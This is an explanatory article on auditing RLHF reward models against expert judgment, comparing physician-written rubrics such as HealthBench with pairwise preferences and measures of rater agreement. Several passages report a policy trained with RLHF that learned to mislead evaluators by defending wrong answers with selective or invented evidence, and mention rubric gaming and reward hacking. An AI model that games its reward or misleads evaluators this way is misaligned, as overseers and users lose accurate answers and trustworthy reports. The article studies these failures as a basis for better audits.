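# Expert-written rubrics and expert pairwise preferences as tests of reward models

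## What does it mean to audit a reward model against experts?

A reward model is an AI model that reads a request and an answer and returns a single number, meant to reflect how highly people would rate the answer. Developers use these scores to train another model, called the policy. The policy writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the policy towards answers that scored well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several answers.

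People's judgments train the reward model, which then takes their place and scores far more answers than they could read. If those people could not tell a sound medical answer from a merely plausible one, the reward model cannot learn the difference from their choices, and training will push the policy towards answers that are plausible, whether or not they are sound. An audit against experts checks for this fault. Physicians, lawyers or physicists judge a set of answers, and an auditor compares the reward model's rankings with theirs.

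### How a reward model learns from pairs

The usual training data are pairs. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that assigns each item a strength on the basis of pairwise choices. In the form that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives for reward models, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

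$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards and $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. If A leads by one point, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 0.73; a lead of two points gives 0.88, and three points 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the penalty is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which comes to about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two.

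The formula uses only the difference between rewards. Adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction, so a reward of 7.2 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on pairs kept out of training, its calibration and its downstream effects, and never by its raw scores. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on such pairs.

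The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, that one number captures everything people care about, and that it doesn't matter who did the choosing (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The last assumption causes the trouble in expert fields, because a cardiologist's choice counts only as much as a layperson's, and there are many more laypeople.

### What non-experts reward

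In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians grade 150 AI-written medical answers for accuracy, then showed a selection to lay participants alongside answers written by doctors. Without knowing the source, participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. Participants also found the AI answers easier to understand, whether or not they were accurate.

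A similar finding in law is harder to interpret. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that lay people who did not know the source were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's. This preference does not show that the model's advice was worse, but lawyers often hedge and set out both sides, and readers without legal training may mistake that caution for weakness. In a small medical study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from three chatbots. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between chatbots, while the lay ratings hardly differed. For one of the chatbots, ChatGPT, lay people tended to find answers harder to follow when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete.

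In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the kind of data developers use to build reward models. They had three physicians relabel 7,034 medical pairs from public preference collections, including Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers. The physicians matched the original label only 60% to 64% of the time. All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time on average. Physicians therefore do differ from the public, but by less than the 60% figure alone would suggest.

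In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) built such a reward model from Chatbot Arena votes and used it to train a policy that answers questions about long passages and argues for its answers. After training, approval from evaluators who had three minutes per question rose by 9.4 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The trained policy defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. These reading-comprehension questions had known answers, so the researchers could measure correctness directly, which is seldom possible in medicine and law.

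### What an audit measures

An audit tests a reward model's rankings against the judgments of experts whose labels were not used to train it. Using separate labels matters because a reward model can fit its training labels without learning anything that carries over to new answers.

Few audits of this kind have been published. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report one of the largest in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses that followed on from the scientists' own papers, then turned the ratings into pairwise preferences. They tested the top three reward models available on RewardBench, a public benchmark, on 5,000 held-out pairs. The best of the three matched the scientist's preference on 53% of pairs for feasibility, 55% for probability of being true and 49% for novelty. A reward model that Bao and colleagues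 trained on other scientists' ratings reached 62%, 67% and 69% in biology. The general models may have done poorly partly because developers train them to score the overall quality of an answer, and nobody had trained these to score novelty.

The best of those three, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, did far better in law. It chose the correct answer in 78% of the 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks on which Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it in *LegalRewardBench*. But the two sets of pairs differ greatly in difficulty. Huang and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear gap in quality and an automatic verdict that a human annotator confirmed, whereas Bao and colleagues used one scientist's preferences among speculative ideas. Accuracy depends on the pairs as well as the reward model, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how the auditor chose them.

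The legal test also shows that comparing kinds of model can mislead when the models differ in size. Purpose-built reward models scored between 63% and 78%, against 87% for Claude Opus 4.7, a general language model asked to act as judge. Huang and colleagues conclude that general preferences transfer poorly to law. But the purpose-built models were all small, and the Skywork model slightly outscored Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size that scored 76%, so size probably accounts for a good part of the gap.

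Accuracy can also fall well below the 50% expected from guessing. *CLR-voyance* (2026) compares automated preference models with verdicts on which two clinicians agreed. For a group of spine patients, the clinicians favoured one model's answers in 85.6% of decisive verdicts. On that comparison, every off-the-shelf preference model but one matched the clinicians less than 15% of the time, so those models' preferences consistently ran against the clinicians'. For obesity patients, agreement on the same comparison was 72% to 80%, so results from one clinic's cases would have poorly predicted results from the other's.

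### Two instruments

An auditor can collect expert judgment through a rubric. For each request, experts write down in advance the criteria for what a good answer must contain and what it must avoid, and give each criterion a weight. A rater then marks each one met or not met. For a question about sudden chest pain, one criterion might be that the answer tells the patient to call an ambulance, and it would have more weight than a criterion about clear wording. The marked criteria show the reasons for the score, and other people, or a model grader (an AI model that judges in an expert's place), can apply the same checklist to new answers. However, an answer earns nothing for qualities the experts did not think to write down.

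The alternative to a rubric is the pairwise preference, known in educational measurement as comparative judgment. An expert reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, which requires recognising quality but not defining it first. The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they assign a value to one. Preferences also have the same form as the data used to train most reward models, so an auditor can compare the two directly. However, a preference does not include the expert's reasons, so an auditor cannot tell, for example, whether a choice between two medical answers was based on the dosage or the prose.

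### Reliability, validity and cost

Reliability is whether other experts would give the same verdict, and validity is whether the verdict tracks real quality. It is unsafe to treat reliability as evidence of validity, as people often do. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved 47% of the policy's wrong answers before it was trained and 70% afterward. If two such evaluators independently judged the same wrong answer from the trained policy, both would approve it about half the time (0.7 × 0.7), or more often if both tended to be swayed by confident arguments. A study that measured only agreement would count each of these cases as a success.

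Expertise reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had clinicians choose between two answers and also rate both for harmlessness and accuracy. In 46% of about 5,200 comparisons, the clinician rated the chosen answer no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one. Most of these were ties; the chosen answer was rated strictly worse in 4%. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Elhassan and colleagues class all three as surface features, but this is debatable for completeness, because leaving out a warning sign makes an answer worse. Still, a clinician's preference doesn't measure the same thing as that clinician's safety rating.

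Cost limits how many expert rubrics and preferences an auditor can collect. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,000 judgments from practising attorneys and valued the time at roughly $48,500, using rates of $125 or $1,000 an hour depending on where the lawyers came from. Lyu and colleagues paid physicians $24 an hour and spent $15,173 on their 7,034 examples, or about five and a half minutes of physician time per example. If the total covers all the work, that time covered three preference labels, a review of a draft rubric and a second physician's check of it.

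### Three ways to count agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{items with the same verdict}}{\text{all items}}$$

Two lawyers who mark ten criteria and match on eight have an agreement of 80%.

Some of those matches would occur even if both lawyers marked at random. Cohen's kappa subtracts them:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

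Here $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. If each lawyer marks five criteria "met" and five "not met", chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. If each lawyer instead marks nine criteria "met" and one "not met", and each fails a different one, they still agree on eight of ten. But chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa drops to −0.11.

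Real studies differ just as sharply. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three law students mark whether each step of a four-step human rights test appeared in a model's legal analysis. The students agreed 97% of the time, with a kappa of 0.14 (in a version for more than two raters). In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models keep to the norms of research integrity, two model graders agreed 96.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.942. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 96% in the first study and 36% in the second. Almost every legal analysis contained every step, so there were too few missing steps to show whether the students would notice one, and their low kappa does not necessarily mean they judged badly.

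Macro F1 serves a different purpose, the comparison of a rater, often a model grader, with a reference such as an expert's marks. For each class, "met" and "not met", it combines the hits (TP), the false alarms (FP) and the misses (FN), and then it averages the two classes with equal weight:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}, \qquad \text{macro } F_1 = \frac{F_1^{\text{met}} + F_1^{\text{not met}}}{2}$$

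Suppose an expert marks eight of ten criteria met, and a grader marks all ten met. The grader agrees with the expert on 80% of the criteria. Its F1 is 16/18, or 0.89, for "met" and 0 for "not met", which average to a macro F1 of 0.44.

### The same rubric as test and as reward

Developers now use rubrics for training policies as well as for testing. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model grades the policy's answer against a rubric, and the grade becomes the reward. One policy was trained with physician-written rubrics from HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, and then tested on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations. It scored 34.8%, compared with 23.9% for a policy whose grader scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

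The test conversations were new to the policy, but their rubrics came from the same project as the training rubrics and reflected the same habits and priorities. The policy may therefore have gained partly by learning to meet HealthBench rubrics in particular. Some of the gain is probably broader, since policies that Gunjal and colleagues trained on rubrics for science questions also improved on a multiple-choice science exam, by up to 7% in relative terms. An auditor who uses a rubric to test such a policy, or its reward model, needs to know which rubrics were used in training. If the audit rubric closely resembles them, the result can be inflated even without rubric gaming, which means raising the score without improving the answer.

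### No neutral measure of quality

In law and much of medicine, there is no record of the true quality of answers, so we can't choose between rubrics and preferences by checking both against it. Yang and colleagues write that each method "is itself a definition of quality", so neither can serve as the standard for judging the other.

Researchers have tried three ways to compare rubrics with pairwise preferences. They can measure how well raters agree under each method, but this tests only reliability. They can check each method against an outside indicator if there is one, such as an answer key or examination marks. In law the obvious indicator is who won the case, but a strong brief can lose because of bad facts or an unsympathetic judge. Researchers can also deliberately produce answers of different quality and see which method recovers the intended order, as Yang and colleagues did in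 *JudgmentBench*. The result then depends on whether the answers meant to be better really were.

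## How does each format turn expert judgment into a verdict on a reward model?

An audit compares the reward model's ordering of answers with the experts' ordering. A pairwise preference already provides that ordering, whereas with a rubric the answers are first scored and then ranked by score.

The two formats can lead to very different verdicts, as an example with invented answers and numbers shows. A patient writes that a severe headache came on within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. Answer A is a short reply that tells the patient to go to an emergency department now and asks about warning signs such as a stiff neck. Answer B is long. It includes everything in A, explains possible causes and tells the patient not to drive, but it leaves the emergency advice until near the end and gives the wrong dose for a painkiller.

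### The rubric route

Physicians give each criterion positive points for something a good answer does or negative points for a fault, and a rater marks both answers.

| Criterion (constructed) | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to go to emergency care now | +10 | met | met |
| Asks about warning signs | +5 | met | met |
| Explains possible causes | +3 | not met | met |
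| Tells the patient not to drive | +3 | not met | met |
| Advises waiting to see if the headache passes | −8 | not met | not met |
| Score | | 15/21 = 0.71 | 21/21 = 1.00 |

B's two faults cost it nothing, because no criterion covers doses or the position of the emergency advice.

The scores in the last row follow the formula of HealthBench, which Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, set out in full:

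$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. An answer meets a negative criterion when it has the fault described, which lowers the total. The denominator includes only the positive points, so the highest possible score is 1.

B leads A by 0.29, so the rubric implies a preference for B. The auditor now looks up the two rewards. If the reward model also scores B higher, the pair counts as correct. Over many pairs, this gives

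$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs where the reward model and the experts favour the same answer}}{\text{pairs where the experts favour one answer}}$$

The same formula works for pairwise preferences, with the experts' own choices in place of the choices that the rubric implies.

Studies that reuse HealthBench vary the scoring, but only some of the variations can change an audit's result. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an answer that avoids the fault described by a negative criterion earns that criterion's points. A then scores (15 + 8)/29 = 0.79 and B scores 29/29 = 1. This rule shrinks B's lead to 0.21 but cannot change the order of two answers to the same request, because it adds the same 8 points to both scores and divides both by 29.

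Raising negative scores to zero, however, can erase a preference. Shi and colleagues describe an official protocol in which a single conversation can score below zero, and only the average over all conversations is limited to the range from 0 to 1. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) limits every answer's score. Suppose one answer to the headache patient only advises waiting, and another also explains causes and warns against driving. They earn −8/21 and −2/21, or −0.38 and −0.10. Raising both to zero produces a tie, which removes the pair from the audit. A policy may write many such answers early in training, so an auditor should keep the negative scores.

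### HealthBench

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 conversations, each worth between −10 and +10 points, and the median conversation has 11 criteria. Models generated most of the conversations. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a version in the UK AI Security Institute's collection of tests, the largest themes are global health (22% of conversations) and responding under uncertainty (21%). About 10% test whether a model recognises an emergency and sends the user to the right care, as in the headache case.

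Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria and accuracy for 33%. The rest concern awareness of context (16%), communication (8%) and following instructions (4%). *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* classifies 76.1% of the criteria as presence-based, which reward an answer for containing something, and 22.5% as absence-based, which require it to be free of a fault. An answer can therefore raise its score considerably by saying more, as B does.

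This may help explain why physicians who answered HealthBench conversations without AI help scored 0.13, against 0.60 for OpenAI's o3 model, according to the figures that Inspect Evals reproduces from the original study. Few people would conclude that o3's advice is several times better than a physician's. Physicians probably write less, and a short answer to a real patient can leave out much that another physician, writing a rubric at leisure, would include. A rubric score measures how much of the experts' list an answer covers, not how closely the answer resembles what an expert would say.

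Physicians wrote most criteria for one conversation each, but 34 *consensus criteria* recur across conversations and cover behaviour that physicians agreed was important. A smaller version of the benchmark uses only these, on 3,671 conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, describe 60,896 judgments that 186 of the physicians made on 29,511 combinations of an answer and a consensus criterion. Most combinations had two raters, and the raters disagreed on 22.5% of them. Most evidence on the reliability of HealthBench marking comes from these 34 criteria, and it may not apply to the tens of thousands written for one conversation each.

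A model usually grades the answers. It receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and returns a single verdict, so grading an answer against 11 criteria takes 11 judgments. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) follows this official template. Judging each criterion separately should make a good impression on one less likely to affect the verdict on the next.

OpenAI designed HealthBench to test models that write answers. Using it to audit a reward model requires collecting at least two answers to each conversation, scoring them with the rubric and checking whether the rewards put them in the same order. Gunjal and colleagues ran a similar test on AI judges. For roughly 3,000 HealthBench conversations, they paired an answer that practitioners had approved with a deliberately altered version of it, and counted how often a judge gave the approved answer the higher score. Judges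 of every size did better when they had the rubric, and small ones improved most. The researchers knew which answer was right because they had altered the other one, but edited answers may differ more obviously than two answers from the same policy.

### A minimum before any credit

HealthBench uses additive aggregation, which means that the score is a weighted sum and easy points can make up for a missed essential. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, chose a different rule for their Chinese medical benchmark. It has 2,500 cases from 36 specialties, each with exactly 30 criteria of equal weight and no negative points. An answer that meets fewer than ten criteria gets nothing. From there, credit rises in equal steps:

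$$\text{credit} = \frac{\max(0,\; n - 9)}{21}$$

where $n$ is the number of criteria met. Nine criteria earn 0, ten earn 0.05, twenty earn 0.52 and all thirty earn 1.

Zheng and colleagues based the threshold on answers that physicians wrote to 285 of the cases. A separate group marked these answers against the rubrics. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, which Zheng and colleagues rounded to ten. The median was nine, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have earned no credit under the resulting rule. Zheng and colleagues describe the threshold as a reference point for coverage, not a standard of clinical safety, and the physicians' results support that description.

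Across 11 leading models, the share of criteria met ranged from 39.6% to 52.1%, while the thresholded score ranged from 17.8% to 32.9%. This gap follows from the scoring formula, though Zheng and colleagues treat it as a sign that many answers collect scattered points without adequate coverage. The best model, GPT-5.2, met an average of 15.6 of 30 criteria. A model with the same average that never fell below ten criteria would score (15.6 − 9)/21, or about 32%, slightly less than GPT-5.2's actual 32.9%. Better evidence for the researchers' concern is that models met 60.2% of generic criteria, such as giving a suitable disclaimer, but only 38.8% of those about the clinical content of the case.

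Because of the threshold, an answer that meets two criteria and one that meets nine both score zero, so the rubric provides no preference between them against which to test a reward model. In 160 of the 2,500 cases, none of the 11 models met ten criteria, so every pair of their answers would tie. Such ties are more likely because Zheng and colleagues removed cases on which their screening models scored above 50%. An auditor could rank answers by the number of criteria met and keep the threshold for deciding whether an answer is good enough to use.

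Equal weights also have a drawback, because with one point per criterion, "go to emergency care now" would count for no more than "explain possible causes". Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not reflect how serious an error is, and leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

### A rubric audit that puts safety first

Penalties do not fully solve the problem. In an example from the Inspect Evals documentation, a patient with diabetes who is afraid of needles asks about starting insulin. The rubric offers 22 positive points and deducts 8 if the answer makes up clinical information. An answer that meets every positive criterion but invents a clinical fact would still earn 14/22, or 0.64. An answer that invents nothing but omits the fear of needles (6 points) and the reason for taking insulin (5 points) would earn 11/22, or 0.50. The rubric would imply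 a preference for the answer with the invented fact.

*ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids such trades by comparing answers in stages. The answer with fewer safety violations wins, whatever else it contains. If they tie on violations, the one with the higher weighted score for accuracy and completeness wins. Extras such as empathy matter only if the answers are still tied. In the headache example, a safety criterion against wrong doses would have put A ahead.

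Geng and colleagues applied this to reward models. An AI model drafted the rubrics, and physicians corrected them in batches of 500 and fed the corrections back as examples. Licensed physicians then independently marked the answers to 795 test requests against the rubrics, agreeing with a weighted kappa of 0.88. The researchers derived 5,505 comparisons on single criteria from these marks and also computed an overall ranking by the staged rule.

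| Reward model | Accuracy and completeness | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM-LLaMA3-8B | 79% | 60% | 59% |
| medical_o1_verifier_3B | 77% | 53% | 51% |
| ProMedical-RM-8B (Qwen3) | 90% | 87% | 87% |

PairRM-LLaMA3-8B, a general reward model, does little better than guessing on overall accuracy. The separate columns show that it usually picks the more accurate or complete answer but often fails to pick the safer one. A developer could use that result to improve the model, for example by adding pairs about safety to the training data.

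The safety figures come from only 230 comparisons, so their margin of error is about six percentage points either way. The 60% is probably better than chance, but the 53% may not be. The high scores in the last row also call for caution, because Geng and colleagues built ProMedical-RM themselves and trained it on rubrics from the same process that produced the test rubrics. They kept the test requests separate, but the model had learned the kind of criteria these rubrics use, and the other two models had not.

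### The preference route

To audit the same reward model with preferences, the auditor shows A and B to several physicians and asks which is better. The auditor hides which model wrote each answer, since a physician may trust one company's models more than another's. The auditor also randomises their order, so that a habit of favouring the first answer cancels out.

AI judges do this too. On JudgeBench, a public test made of answer pairs, the judge in *Open Rubric System* (2026) compares each pair twice, with the order swapped, and two conflicting verdicts count as a tie. A reward model that scores each answer separately does not need this precaution.

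An audit also needs a rule for ties, where experts consider two answers equally good. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) reports that medical experts found no significant difference in correctness in up to half of answer pairs. If physicians have to choose anyway, some of their choices will be close to coin flips, and even an excellent reward model will get about half of those wrong. Most audits therefore allow ties and exclude them when calculating accuracy. But a reward model nearly always scores one answer at least slightly higher, and an audit that excludes ties cannot detect a reward model that strongly favours one of two equally good answers, perhaps the longer one. The policy would still learn from that difference during training. For this reason, *Quark Medical Alignment* adds a term to the training objective that pulls the rewards of tied answers together.

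Suppose that four of five physicians prefer A, and nobody declares a tie. In the Bradley-Terry model, this share of 0.8 corresponds to a difference between the answers' strengths, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$:

$$\theta_A - \theta_B = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

The calculation adds information beyond the four-to-one count only when there are more than two answers, because differences in strength add up. If physicians also prefer B to a third answer, C, by four to one, then A leads C by 2.77. The formula predicts that 94% of physicians would prefer A to C, although none of them has compared the two. Ten answers to one request make 45 pairs, but auditors can fit the formula to judgments on a fraction of those pairs and rank all ten answers. If all five physicians had preferred A to B, the formula would give A an infinite lead, so auditors with few judgments per pair usually add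 a correction that pulls the strengths towards each other.

Five physicians are also a very small sample. If each chose by tossing a coin, at least four would still agree 37.5% of the time. One such pair is therefore weak evidence about A and B, and an audit gets its precision from hundreds or thousands of pairs.

Accuracy counts a pair the same way whether the experts preferred one response by a large or small margin. The share of experts who chose each response allows a stricter test, because the difference between two rewards also predicts that share. A reward one point higher for B predicts that 73% of people would choose it, but only 20% of the physicians did. By comparing many predictions with the observed shares, an auditor can tell whether the reward model tends to be confidently wrong or only slightly off. This matters because confident errors do more damage in training.

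Some public tests of reward models compare more than two answers at a time. RewardBench 2 requires the reward model to score one good answer above several worse ones. With three worse answers, guessing would succeed 25% of the time, compared with 50% for pairs, so a score of 60% on that test is a much better result than 60% on pairs.

### An audit by thousands of scientists

Bao and colleagues used expert preferences to test reward models on scientific hypotheses, at a scale few other studies have matched. They invited 112,101 recent preprint authors in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. An AI model extracted the research question and background from each paper, leaving out the authors' hypotheses, and 26 language models proposed hypotheses in response. Each scientist passed a test on the rating criteria, then rated five hypotheses that differed clearly in meaning, scoring each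 from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 sets of ratings in the final data.

Bao and colleagues turned the ratings into preferences by comparing only ratings from the same scientist, so that differences in how generously scientists rate would not affect the results. They dropped ties and any pair whose result followed from other pairs. For example, if a scientist ranked one hypothesis above a second and the second above a third, they left out the comparison between the first and the third. This avoids counting the same information twice, but it probably makes the test harder because it removes the pairs whose ratings are furthest apart.

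Chance alone would move a result on 5,000 test pairs by about 1.4 points either way. The best general reward model therefore did slightly better than guessing on feasibility (53%) and probability (55%), but no better on novelty (49%).

A reward model can't be expected to match individual scientists every time, so these numbers need a human comparison. Bao and colleagues drew theirs from peer reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer had given two papers different scores, another reviewer favoured the same paper 61% of the time. This comparison is rough because the reviewers judged finished papers, many of them in computer science, rather than one-sentence hypotheses. The reviews of the two papers in a pair could also come from different people, which lowers the agreement. Most hypotheses in the survey had a single rater, so the survey data do not show how often a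 second scientist would have agreed.

The reward models that Bao and colleagues trained on scientists' ratings exceeded 61% accuracy on all three qualities in both biology and social science. In social science, accuracy was 62% for feasibility, 67% for probability and 64% for novelty. So the preferences contain a pattern that a model can learn, and noise in the ratings doesn't fully explain the general reward models' poor results. However, the trained models had the advantage of seeing the scientist's own hypotheses, and scientists tended to rate ideas that resembled theirs as more probable and less novel. Part of what these models learned may be personal taste, which would be less useful for training a policy that serves everyone.

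The study also shows how much the conversion from ratings to preferences can matter. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model, rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9, its ratings matched the scientists' preferences on novelty for only 30% of pairs. When asked directly which of two hypotheses was more novel, it reached 53%. The model often gave both hypotheses the same middling rating, and every tie counted as an error. The direct answers, however, changed with the order of the hypotheses and the wording of the question. Still, a coarse scale can make a judge look much worse than guessing. Short rubrics carry the same risk because two answers of different quality can easily meet the same few criteria.

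### Two verdicts on one reward model

Suppose the reward model gives answer B the higher reward in the headache example. An auditor using the rubric counts the pair as correct because B is better by the rubric, but an auditor using the physicians' preferences counts it as an error because the physicians preferred A. If a test set contained many such pairs, the same reward model would pass one audit and fail the other.

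With the rubric, the auditor can trace every point. Answer A lost six points because it did not explain the causes or warn against driving, and a physician who thinks this unfair can see which criteria to dispute. The auditor can also easily work out the effect of a change. A criterion that deducted seven or more points for a wrong dose would put answer B below A, while a five-point deduction would leave B ahead. The rubric can be reused, which matters because a policy's answers change throughout training, but the work comes at the start. Writing each ClinConsensus case and its rubric took 8 to 16 hours, and reviewing them took another 2 to 4.

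But those reasons explain the rubric score, not the reward, because the reward model returned only a number. It may have scored B higher for its advice about driving or because B is longer, and it gets the same credit in the rubric audit either way. The auditor can narrow down the cause by checking many pairs that differ on one criterion, as Geng and colleagues did for safety. The rubric score also doesn't show that the dose is wrong, so the audit will miss that error unless a rater notices it and reports it separately.

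The physicians' preferences can reflect the wrong dose and the buried advice even though nobody listed these faults beforehand. The auditor learns that the reward model ordered the answers differently from four of five physicians, but not which fault led those four to prefer A. Some of them may have missed the wrong dose and chosen A because it was quicker to read. The auditor could correct the dose in B and ask new physicians to compare the answers again. If they preferred B, the dose was probably why the first group chose A. Each such question needs a new round of expert judgments, and so does each new answer from the policy.

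## Do experts agree more when they mark a rubric or when they compare answers?

After a correction for chance, physicians agree only slightly more when they compare answers than when they mark a rubric. Before the correction, agreement is higher for the rubric, at 77.5% of cases when they mark answers against HealthBench criteria and about 70% when they choose between two medical answers. Agreement depends far more on what the experts have to judge than on which format they use.

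### Where physicians disagree on HealthBench

The rubric figure comes from HealthBench's consensus criteria, on which physicians split in 22.5% of cases (a case is one answer paired with one criterion). To find out where the variation comes from, Borgohain and Mariathas coded each mark as 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met" and fitted the model

$$y = \mu + a_{\text{physician}} + b_{\text{criterion}} + e$$

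where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a$ is a physician's leniency, $b$ is how easy a criterion is to meet, and $e$ is everything else.

| Source of variation in the marks | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The square root of 0.0043 is about 0.07, so a typical physician's rate of "met" marks lies within about seven percentage points of the average. The corresponding figure for criteria is 17 points. Differences in how strictly physicians mark therefore account for very little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the marks of seven outlying physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

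They interpret the remaining 81.8% as noise: physicians react differently to particular cases, or one physician's judgment varies from day to day. But the model has no term for the answer itself, so the remainder also includes differences that both physicians saw, as when one answer plainly meets a criterion and another plainly fails it. The two can be roughly separated using how often two physicians disagree. If they disagree on a share $d$ of cases, their disagreements contribute $d/2$ to the variance. With $d = 0.225$, that is 0.1125, or 62% of the total. After subtracting the 2.4% attributed to the physicians, about 60 of the 81.8 points are disagreement over the particular case, and about 22 are differences between cases on which the physicians agreed.

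Hardly anything predicts which cases physicians will disagree on. The rubric criterion explains 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagree, depending on the statistical model. None of 300 comparisons between medical specialties showed a reliable difference. Physicians did not agree more within their own specialty either, but this is a weak test because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician marked.

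Disagreement peaks on borderline answers. Physicians split on 38.5% of cases where the average share of "met" marks was below one half, and on 1.9% where it was above 94%. Part of this pattern is automatic, because a high share of "met" marks leaves little room for disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas repeated the analysis with a measure of quality that excluded the case being scored. The pattern remained, but quality explained only 3% of the variation.

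Missing information has a clearer effect on agreement. In a separate exercise, physicians labelled conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Raters split on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty (an odds ratio of 2.55). When the uncertainty was in medical knowledge itself, and asking the patient more questions would not have resolved it, they split on 13.4%, practically the same as with no uncertainty.

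This may be because physicians fill the gaps differently. Suppose someone asks how much ibuprofen to take and gives no age or medical history. One physician may picture a healthy adult and accept the standard dose, while another pictures a patient with kidney disease and rejects it. If the evidence on a treatment is mixed, however, both can agree that a good answer should mention this. The three kinds of conversation may also have come with different criteria, so missing context may not account for the whole difference. The labels also explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

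Some of those splits may arise because individual physicians are inconsistent. No physician marked the same case twice, so we can't tell from the HealthBench data how often they would contradict themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline diagnosis, the pathologists repeated their own verdict only 53% of the time.

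### Correcting both formats for chance

Raw percentages from the two formats have different starting points. Physicians marked 77% of HealthBench criteria "met". Two raters who marked at random but kept to that rate would agree on

$$0.77^2 + 0.23^2 \approx 0.65$$

of cases. The observed agreement of 77.5% therefore gives

$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.775 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} \approx 0.36$$

For a choice between two answers in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so the 70% agreement among Lyu and colleagues' physicians gives a kappa of 0.40. Results are similar in other professions. *GDPval* (2025) reports 71% agreement among experts comparing professional work, which gives a kappa of 0.42, and lawyers in JudgmentBench matched their colleagues' majority choice 66.2% of the time.

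These figures are approximate. Most HealthBench cases (94.1%) had exactly two raters, but the rest had three to five, and the 22.5% figure counts a case as split even if only one of five raters dissented. Averaged over pairs of raters, disagreement is 22.0%, which raises kappa slightly, to 0.38.

Pooling the criteria matters more, because some are much easier to meet than others, and two raters who knew only this would already agree more than 65% of the time. Given the variance between criteria in the table, chance agreement within a criterion is about 0.65 + 2 × 0.0286, or 70%, and kappa falls to about 0.25. This stricter figure is arguably better for an audit. An auditor compares two answers to the same request on the same rubric, so agreement that a criterion is generally easy does not help to rank them. However, a rubric score combines several marks, so some of the disagreement averages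 out.

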